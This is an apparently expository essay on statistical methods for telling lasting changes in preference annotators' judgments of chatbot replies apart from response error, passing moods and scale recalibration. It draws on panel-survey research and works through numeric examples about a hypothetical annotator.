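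Hargens and colleagues rejected a model in which the two indexes share errors. It fits the data as well as their solution does, but it requires the errors of two separate organisations to correlate at 0.82, which they considered implausible. Their conclusion therefore depends on knowledge of how the indexes work as well as on the fit.

A chemist's good year and Marta's bad day are both real but temporary. Because they are unrelated to the next wave, the three-wave model counts them as error. Hargens and colleagues point out that the right figure depends on what one wants to measure. It is 0.94 for the articles in a particular year and 0.64 for the propensity to publish. Likewise, a developer who wants to measure Marta's lasting preference should count her bad day as error.

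If annotators also rate some pairs twice within each session, three waves of data can separate temporary shifts from errors in individual answers. Suppose ratings of the same pair an hour apart correlate at 0.85, and the three-wave reliability is 0.70. Then lasting preferences account for 70% of the variance in any one wave, shifts that affect a single session for 15%, and errors in individual answers for the other 15%. This assumes that annotators do not remember their first answers, since memory would raise the 0.85 and inflate the estimated share of temporary shifts.

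### Several questions in each wave

Averaging the answers to several questions about the same concern also reduces error, because independent errors partly cancel while whatever the answers share remains. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, argued on this basis that most Americans have stable political views, which single questions measure badly. One of their scales combined 25 economic questions that the same people answered in an American election survey in 1992 and 1996. People's positions were more stable on scales with more questions. Well-informed people's positions were only a little more stable than other people's, with correlations that were 0.15 higher on average. Ansolabehere and colleagues also reported that party identification, one of the steadiest political attitudes, correlates at 0.75 to 0.85 between waves.

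Averaging the answers to many questions can greatly raise the correlation between waves. Suppose a stable preference shared across the questions contributes a variance of 2 to the answers to each one, and error contributes 6. Answers to the same question in two different waves then correlate at 2/8, or 0.25. In an average of 25 such questions, the error variance falls to 6/25, or 0.24, and the averages correlate at 2/2.24, or 0.89.

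The same calculation also supports the main objection to the method. Suppose answers contain no error, but people's opinions on each question include a temporary part, with a variance of 6, that disappears before the next wave. Averaging again raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.89. An average can even hide a complete reversal. If Marta rates four pairs at +4, −2, +3 and −1 in January and at −2, +4, −1 and +3 in April, she has changed sides on every pair, but her average is +1 both times.

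Freeder and colleagues make this objection and test it by repeating the 25-question analysis separately for people at different levels of political knowledge. In the best-informed fifth, the correlation between 1992 and 1996 rose from 0.49 for a single question to 0.86 for all 25. In the least-informed fifth, it rose from 0.22 to 0.52. If the 25 questions measured one stable preference and differed only in their errors, the correlation in the least-informed fifth would have risen to about 0.88. It stayed lower because of something other than error in single answers, such as real change over the four years or separate opinions on separate questions.

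A latent-variable model keeps the questions apart instead of averaging them. Suppose the annotators judge a pair about driving and a pair about living alone in both January and April, and the ratings have these correlations:

- 0.50 between the two pairs in the same wave
- 0.40 between one pair in January and the other pair in April
- 0.60 between the January and April ratings of the same pair

The first two correlations concern different pairs, so they reflect only what the two judgments share, such as a general concern for independence. The stability of that shared preference is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. Two waves are enough here because the second question takes the place of a third wave. The correlation for the same pair is 0.20 higher than the one for different pairs. If errors are unrelated, that difference comes from lasting opinions about the particular case, such as a belief that driving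 is special because it endangers others.

Alwin (1989), in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, warns that researchers who ask several questions in a single wave will count such case-specific opinions as error. In this example, they would put the reliability of a rating at 0.50, although at least another 0.20 of its variance reflects lasting opinions. The two-wave version can make the shared preference seem less stable than it is, because a bad mood that makes Marta harsher on every pair in January raises the correlation within that wave but not across waves. The model also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that each question relates to the shared preference in the same way in both waves.

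Opinions about a specific case can explain more of the variation in people's answers than the concern the cases share. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, analysed 13 policy questions that Americans answered in January and again in late February 2014; 513 people took part both times. They modelled each answer as the sum of three parts: the person's position on a general left–right scale, a lasting view on the particular issue, and a remainder that differed between the waves. On average, the general position accounted for 14% of the variation, lasting views on single issues for 42%, and the remainder for 45%. Views on marijuana and immigration were relatively stable, but a person's other opinions hardly predicted them.

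With only two waves, Lauderdale and colleagues could not tell how much of that 45% was real change. They found very little sign of movement in a version that let each person's general position change between January and February. The remainder was larger among people with little political knowledge (51%) than among those with more (38%), which fits Freeder and colleagues' findings. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2025), a book by the same three political scientists, similarly concludes from British panels that many people hold meaningful opinions on particular issues in combinations that no party offers.

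An average over many pairs can therefore help a developer find out whether Marta now gives independence more weight in general. But the average is a poor guide to how a chatbot should answer the woman whose father won't stop driving, because Marta's lasting opinion about that case may differ from her usual leaning.

### Latent Markov models for binary labels

Most preference labels record only A or B. Heise's assumptions do not hold exactly for such labels, because someone who truly prefers A can err only towards B, so the error depends on the true preference. Cernat and colleagues recommend either a special kind of correlation for ordered categories or a latent Markov model, which treats the true preference as a hidden state that can change between waves. The simplest version has three parts:

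1. **Starting shares.** In January a share $\pi$ of annotators truly prefer A, and the rest prefer B.
2. **Changes between waves.** From one wave to the next, each annotator's true preference switches with probability $c$. The chance depends only on the current preference, and earlier ones have no further influence. More general versions allow switches from A to B to be more or less common than switches from B to A.
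3. **Answers.** In each wave, an annotator gives the answer that does not match the true preference with probability $e$.

A developer sees only the answers, which can form eight possible sequences over three waves, from AAA to BBB. To find the probability of a sequence, the developer takes each of the eight possible histories of true preferences, multiplies its probability by the probability that it would lead to those answers, and adds up the results. The developer then estimates $\pi$, $c$ and $e$ by finding the values that make the observed counts of the sequences most probable. The shares of the eight sequences must add up to 1, so the data contain seven independent numbers. The model has only three unknowns, so the data also allow some test of whether it fits.

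In this simple version, flip rates alone give a quick estimate. Write $F_{12}$ for the share of annotators whose answers differ between the first two waves, and so on. Then

$$(1-2e)^2 = \frac{(1-2F_{12})(1-2F_{23})}{1-2F_{13}}, \qquad 1-2c = \frac{1-2F_{13}}{1-2F_{12}}.$$

The first formula has the same form as Heise's formula for reliability. The second gives the change rate from April to July, which the model assumes is the same as from January to April. If 21.2% of answers flip over each three-month interval and 24.1% flip over the six months, the error rate is about 10%, and about 5% of annotators truly change their preference in each interval.

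These estimates are fragile too. If the six-month flip rate were 22.7% instead of 24.1%, the estimated rate of change would be about half as high. With 1,000 annotators, that difference is only about one standard error.

The model also gives the probability of each history behind a particular set of answers. Suppose 60% of annotators truly prefer A in January, the error rate is 10%, and 5% change in each interval. Marta answers A, then B, then B. Her answers look like a lasting change of preference, but that is not the likeliest explanation:

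| What happened | Probability, given A, B, B |
|---|---|
| She preferred B all along, and her first answer was an error | 51% |
| Her preference changed from A to B after January | 36% |
| She preferred A all along, and her last two answers were errors | 8% |
| Her preference changed from A to B after April | 4% |
| Any other history | 1% |

Among 1,000 annotators, 400 prefer B at the start, and about 40 of them will choose A by mistake in January. Only about 30 of the 600 who prefer A will have changed their minds by April. If an annotator chose A in January and B in the next two waves, the probability that she changed her mind after January is 36%. Choosing B again in October would raise it only to 39%, because the doubt is about her January answer. If she had judged the pair twice in January and chosen A both times, the probability would be 66% after three waves, assuming that no passing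 mood affected both January answers.

The simple version assumes that everyone has the same error rate and the same chance of changing. Converse's account suggests adding a group of people with no opinion, who choose A half the time in every wave. If such a group exists and the model leaves it out, the estimated error rate for everyone rises. But each addition to the model brings more unknowns, and three waves provide only seven independent numbers, so a developer soon needs a fourth wave or several questions per wave.

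### When annotators see different comparisons

All of these models assume that people answer the same questions in every wave. In ordinary preference collection, an annotator might judge 20 pairs in January and 20 new ones in April, while other annotators judge different pairs. "Prefers A" can't be compared across pairs, because A may be the cautious reply in one pair and the permissive one in the next. A developer has to recode the answers by what the replies contain, for example by marking which reply is more cautious.

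The hidden quantity must change as well, from a preference between two particular replies to a general weight that affects many pairs. One way to do this is to extend the Bradley–Terry model. Write $\theta_{it}$ for how strongly annotator $i$ leans towards safety in wave $t$, and $d_j$ for how attractive the safety-first reply in pair $j$ is for all other reasons, such as clearer writing. Then

$$P(\text{annotator } i \text{ chooses the safety-first reply in pair } j) = \sigma(\theta_{it} + d_j).$$

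Suppose Marta chooses the safety-first reply in 14 of 20 pairs in January and in 9 of 20 new pairs in April. If the safety-first replies are equally attractive in both sets, her $\theta$ has fallen by about 1.05. But the result would be the same if her $\theta$ had stayed the same and the safety-first replies in April were worse written, with $d_j$ lower by 1.05 on average. If other annotators all judged the first set in January and the second in April too, their data would show whether Marta had moved relative to them, but could not distinguish a shift that everyone shared from a change in the replies.

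Some overlap between waves solves this problem. The developer can repeat a fixed set of pairs in every wave, or randomly split the annotators so that half judge the first set in January and the second in April, and the other half do the reverse. Any difference in quality between the sets then affects both waves equally.

A random split still has each person judge each pair only once, so it cannot separate lasting opinions about particular cases from error. Lauderdale and colleagues had the same problem when they analysed only the first wave of their survey. They could estimate how much of the variation came from people's general positions, but they could not separate lasting views on single issues from the unstable remainder. About 86% of the variation would have looked like noise, although roughly half of that came from opinions people still held when they answered again.

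## Whether changed answers last

When annotators switch from reply A to reply B between January and April, their answers in July can show whether the switch lasted. Those who were only in an unusual mood in April should go back to A, while those who came to prefer B should mostly choose it again.

### What a third session should show

Suppose, as before, that 14% of the 1,000 annotators' answers flip within a session and 20% flip over three months. The extra six points could come from moods that last for one session or from lasting changes in preference. These two causes would produce different flip rates between January and July.

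If moods are the cause, and each session brings new ones, July differs from January no more than April does, so 20% of answers flip again. If durable changes are the cause, the earlier formula gives a change rate of 8.3% per interval. An annotator's true preference in July then differs from the one in January if it changed in exactly one of the two intervals, which has a probability of 2 × 0.083 × 0.917, or 15.3%. With response error included, the flip rate is

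$$F_{13} = f + 0.153\,(1-2f) = 0.14 + 0.153 \times 0.72 = 0.25.$$

The 200 annotators who switched between January and April show the same difference. If the changes are temporary, about 100 of them keep their new answer in July and 100 go back. If the changes are durable, about 125 keep it and 75 go back. Many go back even when the changes are durable, because most of the 200 switched only by making a mistake in one of the sessions.

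The result may also fall in between. Let $m$ be the share of annotators whose preference a passing mood reverses in any one session, and $c$ the share whose preference durably changes in each interval. Then

$$1-2F_{12} = (1-2f)(1-2m)^2(1-2c), \qquad 1-2F_{13} = (1-2f)(1-2m)^2(1-2c)^2.$$

If 22% of answers flip between January and July, dividing the second equation by the first gives 1 − 2c = 0.56/0.60, so about 3.3% of annotators durably change in each interval. The first equation then gives $m$ = 2.8%.

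Random variation can hide a gap as small as the one between 20% and 25%. With 1,000 annotators judging one pair each, the difference between the two flip rates has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With 100 annotators, the standard error is about 4.5 points, nearly as large as the gap, so a small panel needs many pairs per person.

### Settled dispositions and active updating

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used third answers to find out how adults' opinions change. They compared two models. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline $U_i$, and every answer departs from it only temporarily:

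$$y_{it} = U_i + \nu_{it}.$$

In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, and whatever moves it becomes part of the new baseline:

$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + \nu_{it}.$$

"Updating" here means any lasting shift, whether or not the person learned something. "Settled" means having a fixed baseline, though a settled person may still give very different answers from one wave to the next.

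Suppose Marta rates the two replies about the father at +6 in January and −2 in April. If her underlying preference has stayed the same, the best forecast for July is the average of her two ratings, +2. If it has changed, the best forecast is −2, and her January rating doesn't improve it.

Kiley and Vaisey combined the two forecasts in one equation for the third wave:

$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \phi\beta\, y_{i2} + (1-\phi)\beta\, y_{i1}.$$

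The weight $\phi$ is the middle wave's share of the two earlier waves' power to predict the third. The settled dispositions model implies that both waves predict the third equally well ($\phi = 0.5$), while the updating model implies that only the middle wave matters ($\phi$ near 1). The other parameter, $\beta$, measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and it is zero if people answer at random.

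Response error pulls $\phi$ towards 0.5. In the earlier illustration of Heise's three-wave method, both groups of annotators had correlations of 0.60 between adjacent waves. In the group whose first and last waves also correlated at 0.60, $\phi$ is 0.50. In the other group, the first and last waves correlated at 0.45. Every change of preference in that group carried over into the next wave, but $\phi$ is only 0.79 because April's ratings contain error, so January's ratings still help to predict July's.

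A low $\phi$ can therefore occur even when everyone's preferences are slowly changing. If reliability is 0.70 and latent preferences correlate at 0.95 from one wave to the next, $\phi$ is 0.56 even though no one has a fixed baseline. Change at that rate hardly matters over one interval, but over ten intervals the latent correlation would fall to 0.60.

### Results from 183 survey questions

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 items from the General Social Survey, covering attitudes, beliefs and behaviour. The data came from three panels between 2006 and 2014, each with three waves about two years apart. For each item, they used the Bayesian information criterion to compare a model that estimated $\phi$ freely with one that fixed it at 0.5. The criterion measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter.

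The fixed version did better for 75 items (about 40%), so those items gave no evidence of updating. The other 108 gave some, but most estimates of $\phi$ across all the items were between 0.5 and 0.6. Averaging a person's answers would usually have predicted their next answer better than using only the latest one. This counts against training methods that give recent choices much more weight, unless there is separate evidence that people have changed.

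One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves, and 147 of those gave the new answer again in the third. If all the changes had been temporary, about 129 would have. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change. They report that this share was below 1% for most questions and above 5% for none.

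That subtraction gives too low a figure. Temporary switchers should split evenly between going back and keeping the new answer. Since the 110 people who went back were temporary switchers, about 110 of the 147 who kept the new answer were too. That leaves 37 lasting changers, or 1.6% of the sample, with a standard error of about 16 people. The figures for other items should also roughly double. Even the corrected count misses people whose change was hidden by an error or followed by another change, though lasting change would still be uncommon if they were included. Among the 1,000 annotators with durable changes, the corrected count would be 50 lasting changers by April, although 83 had really changed.

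Kiley and Vaisey also combined related questions into scales, such as those on abortion and civil liberties. This raised $\beta$ but not $\phi$. Averaging reduces error, so if error had been hiding slow change on these topics, $\phi$ should have gone up. In the example with a $\phi$ of 0.56, raising reliability from 0.70 to 0.90 would raise $\phi$ to 0.66. The scales are therefore better evidence for settled views than the single questions.

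Lasting change was more common when something outside the person helped maintain it. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there who make it easier to keep going. Changes of political party lasted more often than changes in how liberal or conservative people considered themselves. Of the 108 items with some updating, 22 showed a fairly consistent difference by age, and in most of those the updating was concentrated among people aged 30 or under. In eight of the 22, older people updated more, including on whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people may not seriously consider until later in life.

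An annotator's changed judgments about chatbots may drift back to what they were, because they have less outside support than churchgoing or party membership. But chatbots are new, and many annotators may not yet have a settled view to return to.

### Comparing the models on all three answers

The 2020 equation predicts only the third answer, so it learns little from people who gave the same answer twice and then changed. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, therefore fitted models to the means, variances and covariances of all three waves. Their general model for the second and third waves is

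$$y_{it} = \alpha_t + \rho\, y_{i,t-1} + U_i + \epsilon_{it}.$$

If $\rho$ is zero, earlier answers have no effect of their own, and each person's answers vary around a fixed baseline. If $\rho$ is not zero, part of each departure from the baseline carries over to the next wave. Vaisey and Kiley tried four models with updating and two without, and compared the best of each kind. They counted models that combined updating with a fixed baseline as updating models.

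They analysed the same 183 items separately in each panel. A few items did not appear in all three panels, so this gave 536 data sets. The settled dispositions model did better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, and the other 13% were inconclusive. An even simpler model, in which each answer is a fixed disposition plus error and the population average never changes, fitted 83% of the data sets acceptably.

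Only three items favoured updating in all three panels: reading a newspaper, going to a bar, and having a gun in the home. The gun item is a useful check on the method. A gun stays in the home until someone gets rid of it, so a method that found no lasting change in gun ownership would clearly be faulty.

However, gun ownership is an easy check because people report it with a reliability above 0.9, whereas Kiley and Vaisey note that reliability may be as low as 0.5 for confidence in the leaders of major companies. A method that finds lasting change in a well-measured fact might still miss it in a noisy opinion. The results also varied between panels. For 58 questions, at least one panel favoured settled dispositions and at least one other favoured updating. Vaisey and Kiley suggest that for some of these questions, such as church attendance and support for legalising marijuana, too few people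 changed durably for the change to be detected in every panel.

Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that the baseline, $U_i$, contains both what a person thinks and any lasting bias in how the person answers, and that three waves are not enough to separate them. If Marta has always picked the longer reply, the model will classify her as settled. If she picks up the habit between January and April and keeps it, the model will treat the change as updating.

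People with fixed baselines also differ in how firm their opinions are. Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, examined 544 items from ten panel data sets to separate people with durable opinions from people who form a new answer each time. Kiley concludes that attitudes are stable on average over the long term, but that this often hides much short-term instability. An annotator who forms a new answer each time may be predictable on average but unreliable on any single pair.

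### A fixed baseline, slow change and error together

People can have both a settled baseline and opinions that drift around it for months. Trait-state-error models allow for this by dividing each answer into three parts. In the version set out by Usami (2026), in *Matrix Decomposition-Based Approach to Estimate the STARTS Model*, they are:

$$y_{it} = s_i + y^{*}_{it} + \epsilon_{it}, \qquad y^{*}_{it} = b\, y^{*}_{i,t-1} + d_{it}.$$

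Here $s_i$ is the person's fixed baseline, $y^{*}_{it}$ is a slowly changing departure from it, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is error. A share $b$ of the departure carries over from one wave to the next, and $d_{it}$ is a new influence. For Marta, $s_i$ might be a general concern for safety, and $y^{*}_{it}$ a stricter attitude towards elderly drivers that fades over the year after her neighbour's accident. As in Heise's model, the error term includes moods that last a single session.

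The models predict different correlations as the gap between waves grows. Suppose ratings three months apart correlate at 0.71. The last column of the table assumes that the fixed baseline accounts for 50% of the variance, slow change for 30% and error for 20%, with $b$ = 0.7.

| Gap between ratings | Fixed baseline and error | Slow change and error | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
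| 6 months | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 9 months | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 30 months | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

If the size of each part stays constant, the model has three unknowns: the share of variance due to the baseline, the share due to slow change, and $b$. Three equally spaced waves give correlations over only two different gaps, which is too few. Four waves give a third. Write $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ for the correlations over one, two and three intervals. Then

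$$b = \frac{r_2 - r_3}{r_1 - r_2}, \qquad \text{slow share} = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{b(1-b)}, \qquad \text{fixed share} = r_1 - b \times \text{slow share}.$$

The unrounded correlations in the last column are 0.710, 0.647 and 0.603, and the formulas recover the values of 0.7, 30% and 50% that produced them.

Four waves are often too few in practice, because the estimates depend on small differences between correlations. With 1,000 annotators, the standard error of $r_3$ is about 0.02. If $r_3$ were one standard error too low, at 0.583, the estimate of $b$ would be 1.02, implying that departures grow instead of fading. *Modeling reciprocal effects in medical research* (Usami, Todo and Murayama, 2019) reports that impossible estimates, such as negative error variances, occur often with this kind of model. Its simulations also showed that some models of this family can fail even when they are correct.

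Researchers can reduce the problem by specifying in advance which parameter values are plausible. *More stable estimation of the STARTS model* (Lüdtke, Robitzsch and Wagner, 2018) develops a Bayesian approach that does this. Usami warns that it can bias the results if the values chosen in advance are far from the truth, and proposes a method that does not need them. Collecting more waves of data also helps. Usami cites a study of burnout among 5,509 Australian school principals over eight waves, in which the fixed baseline and the slowly changing part accounted for almost equal shares of the variance, and fluctuations on a single occasion for somewhat less. A test for lasting change that allowed only for a fixed baseline and error would have described these principals badly, because it leaves out the slowly changing part.

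### Longer panels and the size of the change

The General Social Survey panels covered only four years, which may be too short to show slow changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) analysed 428 measures from six long-running panels in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Its life course adaption model fits a straight line over time for each person, with its own starting point and slope. One person may slowly become more religious while another becomes less so, and either person's answers may temporarily depart from their line.

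In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report that Lersch's model did best in the comparison for 297 of the 428 measures, and the settled dispositions model for 112. The rest were inconclusive, and none favoured active updating. Lersch concludes that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout their lives.

The changes Lersch found were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. If the annotators' ratings have a variance of 8, that is 0.2 points on the scale from −10 to +10. A few people could still have changed a lot. Lersch also found that personal culture fluctuated substantially from year to year, so a developer comparing two annual waves would see far more temporary than lasting change.

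Edelmann and colleagues, who include Kiley and Vaisey, argue that much of the disagreement arose because both sides had counted how many items showed any lasting change. A big enough sample followed for long enough will show some change on almost any question, so the count is little help in judging whether the change matters. Vaisey and Kiley had already acknowledged this limitation in their own method.

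Edelmann and colleagues therefore estimated how much change there was. They fitted Lersch's model to 609 items from seven panel surveys and divided the variance in the answers into lasting differences between people, $V(D)$, change along each person's line, $V(C)$, and fluctuation around the lines. Their measure is the share of the systematic variance that comes from change:

$$\omega = \frac{V(C)}{V(C) + V(D)}.$$

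If differences between people account for 63% of the variance, change for 7% and fluctuation for 30%, $\omega$ is 0.07/0.70, or 10%. Across the 609 items, the median $\omega$ was 9.4% and the highest was 26%. $\omega$ also shows differences that a yes-or-no test misses. The 2020 study found updating in both confidence in the press and confidence in religious leaders, but $\omega$ was 16% for the press and 5% for religious leaders.

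The result depends on how long people are observed. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped each person's last wave, $\omega$ fell for most questions, so the short panels had missed some change. The result also depends on assuming that people change in a straight line. If Marta moves towards independence for two years and then back again, the line fitted to her answers is nearly flat, and the method counts most of her movement as fluctuation.

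Most of these items are opinions and habits, and only some concern values. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed values directly, using 11 years of data from a nationally representative panel. People who joined before their fifties shifted towards more socially focused values, and after that age values mostly seemed to stabilise. A developer who keeps the same annotators for a decade can therefore expect some real change, especially in younger ones. Over three months, most changed answers are much more likely to be temporary.

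### Before and after a known shock

These averages come from mostly ordinary years. A major event gives researchers a date around which preferences might change, and they can check whether the answers move at that time and stay moved. The American presidency changed hands between the 2008 and 2010 waves of the General Social Survey, and the three panels caught this at different points. Kiley and Vaisey estimated their equation separately in each panel for a question about confidence in the leaders of the executive branch:

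| Panel | When the president changed | Weight on the middle wave ($\phi$) | Predictive power ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | Between the second and third waves | Not informative | 0.10 |
| 2008–2012 | Between the first and second waves | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 2010–2014 | No change | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The estimates closely track the timing of the event. When the change came before the middle wave, people's new answers lasted and their old ones became almost useless for prediction. When it came after the middle wave, neither earlier answer helped much in predicting the last one.

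But the answers could have changed without anyone's values changing. The question was about different leaders after the election, so a loyal Democrat with the same outlook could switch from little confidence to a lot. People also made lasting changes to their answers about whether they could find a good job, during a period that included the Great Recession. They may have been describing the job market accurately.

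Gay rights is a better candidate for a real change of opinion. Between 2006 and 2014, leading Democrats, including President Obama, came out in favour of gay marriage, and some Republican leaders began to support it. All six questions on gay rights showed updating. Public support for legalising marijuana also shifted considerably in those years, but there was little sign that individuals had changed their minds, and Kiley and Vaisey attribute most of that shift to younger people replacing older ones. The comparison shows that individuals can change durably on a prominent issue, but not that politicians caused the change, because there was no similar group of people who had not heard about the politicians' support.

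Edelmann and colleagues mention attitudes to vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic as a case where lasting updating might be expected, because the issue was new. To test for it, a researcher would need answers from before the pandemic, from its height, and from well afterwards. Suppose annotators had compared replies to a man with a cough who wants to visit his grandmother. If the share preferring the reply that tells him to stay at home was 50% in January 2020, 65% that April and 54% two years later, then 11 points of the 15-point rise would have been temporary.

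Like stability, the weight $\phi$ does not detect a shift that everyone shares, because the constant $\alpha$ absorbs it, so the researcher also has to compare the averages. The remaining four points might have a cause other than the pandemic, since other things could have changed people's answers over two years and few people were untouched by the pandemic to serve as a comparison. Comparing places where the outbreak was severe with places where it was mild would help. Even a lasting difference between these places could reflect a new belief about how easily coughs spread disease rather than a change in values.

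## Changes in the question, the scale and the people asked

Answers can shift for years without any change in people's values. Suppose annotators rate reply B, the one with a plan for a conversation with the father, for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 7. Marta gives it a 5 in January and a 4 in April, July and October. Her rating stays lower, but her opinion of the reply may not have changed. She may have become a stricter rater, or she may now understand "helpful" differently. A group's average rating can also fall because different people are answering, or because newer models have changed what people expect.

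### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Researchers who surveyed employees before and after training programmes ran into the same problem. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) defines three kinds of change that Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished in 1976. In alpha change, the thing being measured changes, while people understand the question and use the scale as before. In beta change, people recalibrate the scale, so they might rate the same behaviour 2 at first and 3 later. In gamma change, they redefine the concept they are rating.

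For an annotator, the thing being measured is the latent preference, which here means how good Marta finds the reply:

| Kind of change | What happens to Marta | Her rating of reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | She comes to care more about the father's independence, which the reply respects | 5 → 6 |
| Beta | She likes the reply as much as before, but now keeps a 5 for better ones | 5 → 4 |
| Gamma | She used to take "helpful" to mean "tells the woman what to do" and now takes it to mean "supports her" | 5 → 6 |

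The alpha and gamma changes produce the same ratings, so the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish them. An alpha change also may not be a change of values, because Marta could like the reply more after learning a new medical fact.

Even highly reliable answers can measure the wrong concept. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer very consistently, but not about what the developer meant.

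Bedeian and colleagues proposed a way to detect beta change. At each wave, people rate both how things are and how they would like them to be. The researcher then fits a line to each person's ideal ratings across many questions:

$$\text{ideal}_2 = a + b \times \text{ideal}_1.$$

If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, the person's scale has stayed the same. If all Marta's ideal ratings drop by one point, $a$ is −1 and $b$ is 1, so a 5 in January corresponds to a 4 in April. Her lower rating of reply B would then reflect no real change.

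The technique assumes that a shift in someone's ideals can only be a change of scale or concept. That may be reasonable in a survey about teamwork, but a change in values is likely to show up in people's ideals. If Marta came to want chatbots to defer more to old people's wishes, the correction could remove the change a developer hoped to find.

### Response shift in patients

Some people with life-threatening illnesses report that their quality of life is stable or even improving. Health researchers explain this partly by response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines this as any change in scores that a change in the thing being measured doesn't fully explain. For example, someone rates their back pain 5 out of 10, then has a far more painful kidney stone. They now rate the same back pain 3, because their idea of the worst pain imaginable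 has changed. In interviews, patients also describe comparing themselves with sicker people, according to *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 studies.

Researchers usually name three sources of response shift. Recalibration corresponds to beta change, and reconceptualisation to gamma change. The third, reprioritisation, means that some parts of the concept come to matter more than others, as when friendships become more important than mobility after a disabling car crash.

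Vanier and colleagues list "a change in the respondent's values" as a definition of reprioritisation. A researcher who only wants to compare health before and after treatment may want to remove the effect of this change from the scores. A developer studying value change should keep it, so methods that correct for every kind of response shift are unsuitable for that purpose.

Small response shifts seem to be common. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies, which detected response shift in 793 of the 4,868 possible effects they tested for, or 16%. Median recalibration was mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations. That is about three or four times the average change in personal culture that Lersch found over ten years, so recalibration could easily hide a change of that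 size or be mistaken for one. But annotators may recalibrate less than patients, because few go through anything like a serious illness between waves.

### Testing measurement invariance

To test measurement invariance (whether questions relate to the latent preference in the same way at every wave), a researcher needs several questions about the same thing. Suppose the annotators rate how clear, useful, respectful and warm reply B is, in January and again in July. A standard model for the answer to question $j$ in wave $t$ is

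$$y_{jt} = \tau_{jt} + \lambda_{jt}\,\eta_t + \epsilon_{jt}.$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the annotator's overall opinion of the reply, and $\epsilon_{jt}$ covers error and anything specific to the question. The loading $\lambda_{jt}$ is how many points the answer rises when the overall opinion rises by one. The intercept $\tau_{jt}$ is the expected answer when the overall opinion is zero, and the researcher can set that zero point at the January average.

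The test has three steps:

1. **Same factors.** The researcher checks whether the same questions go together in both waves. Suppose all four ratings rise and fall together in January, but in July warmth varies separately from the rest. Annotators then no longer treat warmth as part of what makes the reply good. This is gamma change, and an average of all four ratings no longer measures the same thing.
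2. **Same loadings.** The researcher requires each loading to be equal in both waves and checks whether the model fits much worse. If it does, some question has become more or less closely tied to the overall opinion. For example, the loading for respect might rise from 0.5 to 1. Health researchers read this as reprioritisation, so it may be a sign of changed values.
3. **Same intercepts or thresholds.** The researcher also requires the intercepts to be equal. If warmth ratings in July are half a point lower than the overall opinion predicts, annotators have become stricter about warmth. This is beta change.

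For yes-or-no answers, the last step uses thresholds instead of intercepts. A threshold is the point on the unobserved scale where the answer switches from no to yes. Suppose annotators' opinions of a set of replies follow a bell curve, and they call the top half "acceptable". If their threshold rises by half a standard deviation, the share they call acceptable drops from 50% to 31%, even though they like the replies as much as before.

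If the model passes all three steps, the researcher can attribute a change in the average answers to a change in the average overall opinion. *The Bergen–Yale Sexual Addiction Scale (BYSAS)* reports such a result for a questionnaire that people answered three times over two years. If nothing has changed, the measure of misfit should rise by about one point for each added restriction. Requiring equal loadings added 10 restrictions and raised misfit by 2.67, and requiring equal thresholds added 34 restrictions and raised it by 32.22. Neither increase was larger than chance would produce.

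*Response shift after coronary revascularization* (Oreel, Nieuwkerk and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 191 heart patients in Amsterdam, taken a week before they had bypass surgery or a procedure to widen their arteries and again three months after it. Their answers to a questionnaire on general health, which covered areas such as pain, energy and social life, showed recalibration and reprioritisation. Their answers to another questionnaire, on the effects of heart disease, showed reconceptualisation.

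Oreel and colleagues did not find that these shifts affected the estimated changes in health. Correcting for them did not make the estimates agree better with patients' own accounts of how much they had improved. Some of the shifts may be chance findings, because the researchers tried many possible shifts one at a time and kept those that improved the fit.

Reprioritisation was linked to how fully patients had made the disease part of their life story, which would fit a real change in what mattered to them. But the researchers tested seven patient characteristics, and this was the only significant link. If none of them had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 30%.

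*Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes two assumptions behind the test, which can miss a shift when either is false. The first is that only a minority of the questions have shifted. If annotators become half a point stricter on all four questions, and the loadings are equal, the model will show a half-point drop in their overall opinion and no beta change. The second is that most people who shift do so in the same direction. If half the annotators become stricter and half become more lenient by the same amount, the average intercepts stay the same.

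### Anchor items and vignettes

An anchor item can reveal a shift that affects every question. The developer shows annotators exactly the same reply in every wave and treats any change in its average rating as a change in the scale. Subtracting that change from the change in the other ratings gives a corrected estimate:

$$\text{corrected change} = (\text{new replies}_2 - \text{old replies}_1) - (\text{anchor}_2 - \text{anchor}_1).$$

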